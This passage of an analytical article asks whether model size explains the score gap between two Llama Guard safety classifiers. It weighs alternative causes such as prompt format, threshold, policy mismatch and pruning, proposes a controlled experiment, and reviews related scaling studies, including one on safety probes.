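Format remains a possible cause in other tests. On GuardSet-X, the 12B model catches only 3.8% of unsafe items for the EU AI Act and 3.4% for GDPR, compared with 38.7% and 24.5% for the 8B. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* calls the 12B a "drop-in replacement" for the 8B, but Llama 4 marks conversation turns with different special tokens from Llama 3. A tester who changed the model but kept the old markers would be using a format the 12B wasn't trained on.

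**Chance.** Luck can't explain the overall pattern. The 12B model scores lower on all seven English prompt tests in the Qwen team's report and on all ten general prompt tests in *YuFeng-XGuard*. If the guards were equally good, one of them would score higher on all ten about once in 500 tries. Both papers also report the 12-point gap on multilingual replies.

**Threshold.** Red Hat AI reports both recall and F1 for the 12B model, so its threshold can be roughly checked on two prompt tests. On OpenAI Moderation, its recall of 78.7% and F1 of 73.9 imply a false-positive rate of about 15%. On ToxicChat, its recall of 51.9% and F1 of 43.3 imply about 13%. Under the normal-curve model, no other threshold would give a noticeably higher F1 on either test. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports scores of 79.0 and 48.4 for the 8B model, so the threshold probably doesn't explain the 12B's lower scores on these tests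 (false-positive rates and F1 limits calculated from the published figures).

The threshold seems to help the 12B model on GuardSet-X, where it has the higher F1 in ten of the 12 areas. In five of those ten (the three social-media areas, code and cybersecurity), it leads because it flags more, with a higher false-positive rate and a lower d′ (calculated from the published F1 and recall). In the other five, its d′ is higher too, though both guards separate harmful from harmless items poorly. *YuFeng-XGuard* gives only F1 for the SEval2.0 prompts, so the 12B model's nine-point lead there could come from either strictness or ability.

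**Safety policy.** Both model cards list the same 14 harm categories, so a difference between the guards' own lists can't be the cause, but a mismatch with the benchmarks' policies still could be. On Meta's test, which follows the shared categories, the 12B model catches more unsafe English replies than the 8B (69% against 65%) and wrongly flags fewer safe ones (11% against 14%). A change of threshold can't explain a lead on both measures.

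A policy mismatch would produce this pattern, in which a guard does better under its own rules and worse under other people's. But the evidence comes from the developer's own test, which covers only replies. The test also disagrees with the Qwen team's results in languages other than English. Meta reports a tie across seven languages, while the Qwen team found the 12B model 12 to 13 points behind on replies in French, Spanish and Italian, all among Meta's seven.

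Scores in Meta's two model cards can't be compared directly. The 8B has an F1 of 93.9 on English replies in its own card but 53 in the 12B's card, where the 12B has 61. The test in the later 12B card seems much harder, and only about 15% of its items are unsafe, compared with about 43% in the earlier test (both shares calculated from the published rates).

The two guards clearly fail the training check, since one is based on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on a pruned Llama 4 Scout. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers has one shared sub-network, or expert, that processes every token, and 16 others that process only the tokens a router sends them. Meta deleted the 16 experts and the router, kept the shared expert, and went on to safety training without any further pretraining. The remaining network had never run without the deleted parts before, and Meta's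 model card includes no test of how much the pruning hurt performance.

The 12B's parameter count also includes an image encoder, which is not used for text prompts. About a quarter of its safety training data contained images. The text data also changed, because Meta combined the training sets of two earlier guards and added new multilingual examples.

The choice of base model alone can change the score by more than the gap on English prompts. *CompanionSafe* (2026), which develops a guard for AI companions, fine-tuned three 8B models on the same data with the same settings and random seed. F1 was 77.5 for the version built on Llama Guard 3, 75.3 for Qwen3 and 69.9 for Qwen3Guard. The scores differed by up to 7.6 points with no change in size, although each base was trained only once.

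The published data rule out a difference between the two guards' category lists as the cause, and chance as the general explanation. They also make the threshold an unlikely cause on two tests. Pruning, the base model, the training data, the benchmarks' policies and size itself all remain possible, and no further analysis of these scores could separate them. The two guards are different products that differ in more than size.

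### An experiment that would isolate size

A clean experiment would hold everything else fixed:

1. Take at least four sizes from one base family.
2. Train each on the same examples, in the same order and for the same number of steps, with one policy and one template.
3. Repeat every run with at least five random seeds, which change details such as the starting values of newly added weights.
4. Test all the guards on new items labelled under the training policy, half of them safe.
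5. Publish every guard's score for every item.

The learning rate is an exception to the rule of identical settings, because a rate that suits a small model can make a large one unstable. Each size should get the same number of tries to find a good rate on separate validation data.

Item-level scores would let anyone run the paired test, choose a threshold or drop a disputed category. The paired test also needs fewer items. Suppose two guards are each about 90% accurate, differ by one percentage point and disagree on 6% of items. A paired test would need about 4,700 items to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Testing each guard on a separate sample would take about 14,000 items per guard. Most of the benchmarks discussed so far have fewer than 4,700 items.

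Repeating the experiment with a second training mix would show whether the effect of size depends on the data. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a paper on guards for AI agents, similarly compared training mixes at several model sizes. On its own benchmarks, the same mix scored highest at every size, and the mixes' scores differed by no more than one or two points.

### Studies that come close

*StepSafe* (2026), which trains guards to intervene at the right moment, used the same data and settings for Qwen3 4B and 8B. The 8B guard's accuracy was 77.2%, compared with 76.5% for the 4B. Three runs of the 4B with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the 8B varies as much, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, the same as the gap between the two guards.

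However, the 8B guard let fewer attacks succeed than the smaller one (21.7% against 27.6%) and scored lower on utility (74.8 against 80.0). Both differences are several times larger than the variation between seeds. The larger guard seems to be stricter but little or no more accurate.

Other comparisons vary more than size. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and a 0.3B model with the same learning rate and found no significant advantage for the larger model on two datasets. But the models come from different families, and the larger one trained with batches a quarter the size of the smaller one's, so it made four times as many updates in each pass through the data.

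*Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification* (2025) tested Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B. The 3B model beat the 8B in one category. After a further test on the three categories with the most data, the paper concludes that such exceptions reflect real differences in how the models respond to types of content. More data makes sampling error less likely, but with only one model at each size, a peculiarity of the 3B or 8B model would look the same as an effect of size.

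*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) comes closest to the ideal design. Wu and Wei trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, on seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5B to 72B, and on 13 models from four other families. They used the same labels for every size, up to a million per task, and trained each probe with three seeds. The six tasks included general harm, jailbreaks and violations of a stated policy, each with a fixed test set of 36,000 items. As in GuardSet-X, the items came in pairs with nearly the same wording.

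Wu and Wei measured error as 1 − AUC. With N as the model's size in billions of parameters, the error at a million labels followed

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

For Qwen2.5 models judging whether statements were true, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22, so each doubling in size cut the error by about 14%. The error fell from 0.18 at 0.5B to 0.056 at 72B. The same formula fitted all six tasks and all five families, though the reduction in error per doubling ranged from 7% for Ministral-3 to 24% for Qwen3.5. The fit was loosest for policy violations, where the labels came from a mixture of human votes, listed categories and language models.

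The formula also helps explain why neighbouring sizes in a guard series get such similar scores. Going from 4B to 8B parameters on the truth task would raise AUC by only about 1.6 points (calculated from the fitted values), a gain that a different threshold or a small test set could easily hide.

Larger models also needed fewer labels. The 0.5B model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best performance, while the 72B model needed about 240. This is evidence against the idea that a large model needs more labels before it can classify well, at least when the model itself doesn't change.

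A probe trains only a small readout and leaves the language model unchanged, whereas guard developers usually change the model itself. For a 7B model, the simpler version of the readout has 3,584 weights. Wu and Wei's probe results are good evidence that larger base models contain more usable information about harm, but they wouldn't show a reversal that arises during fine-tuning.
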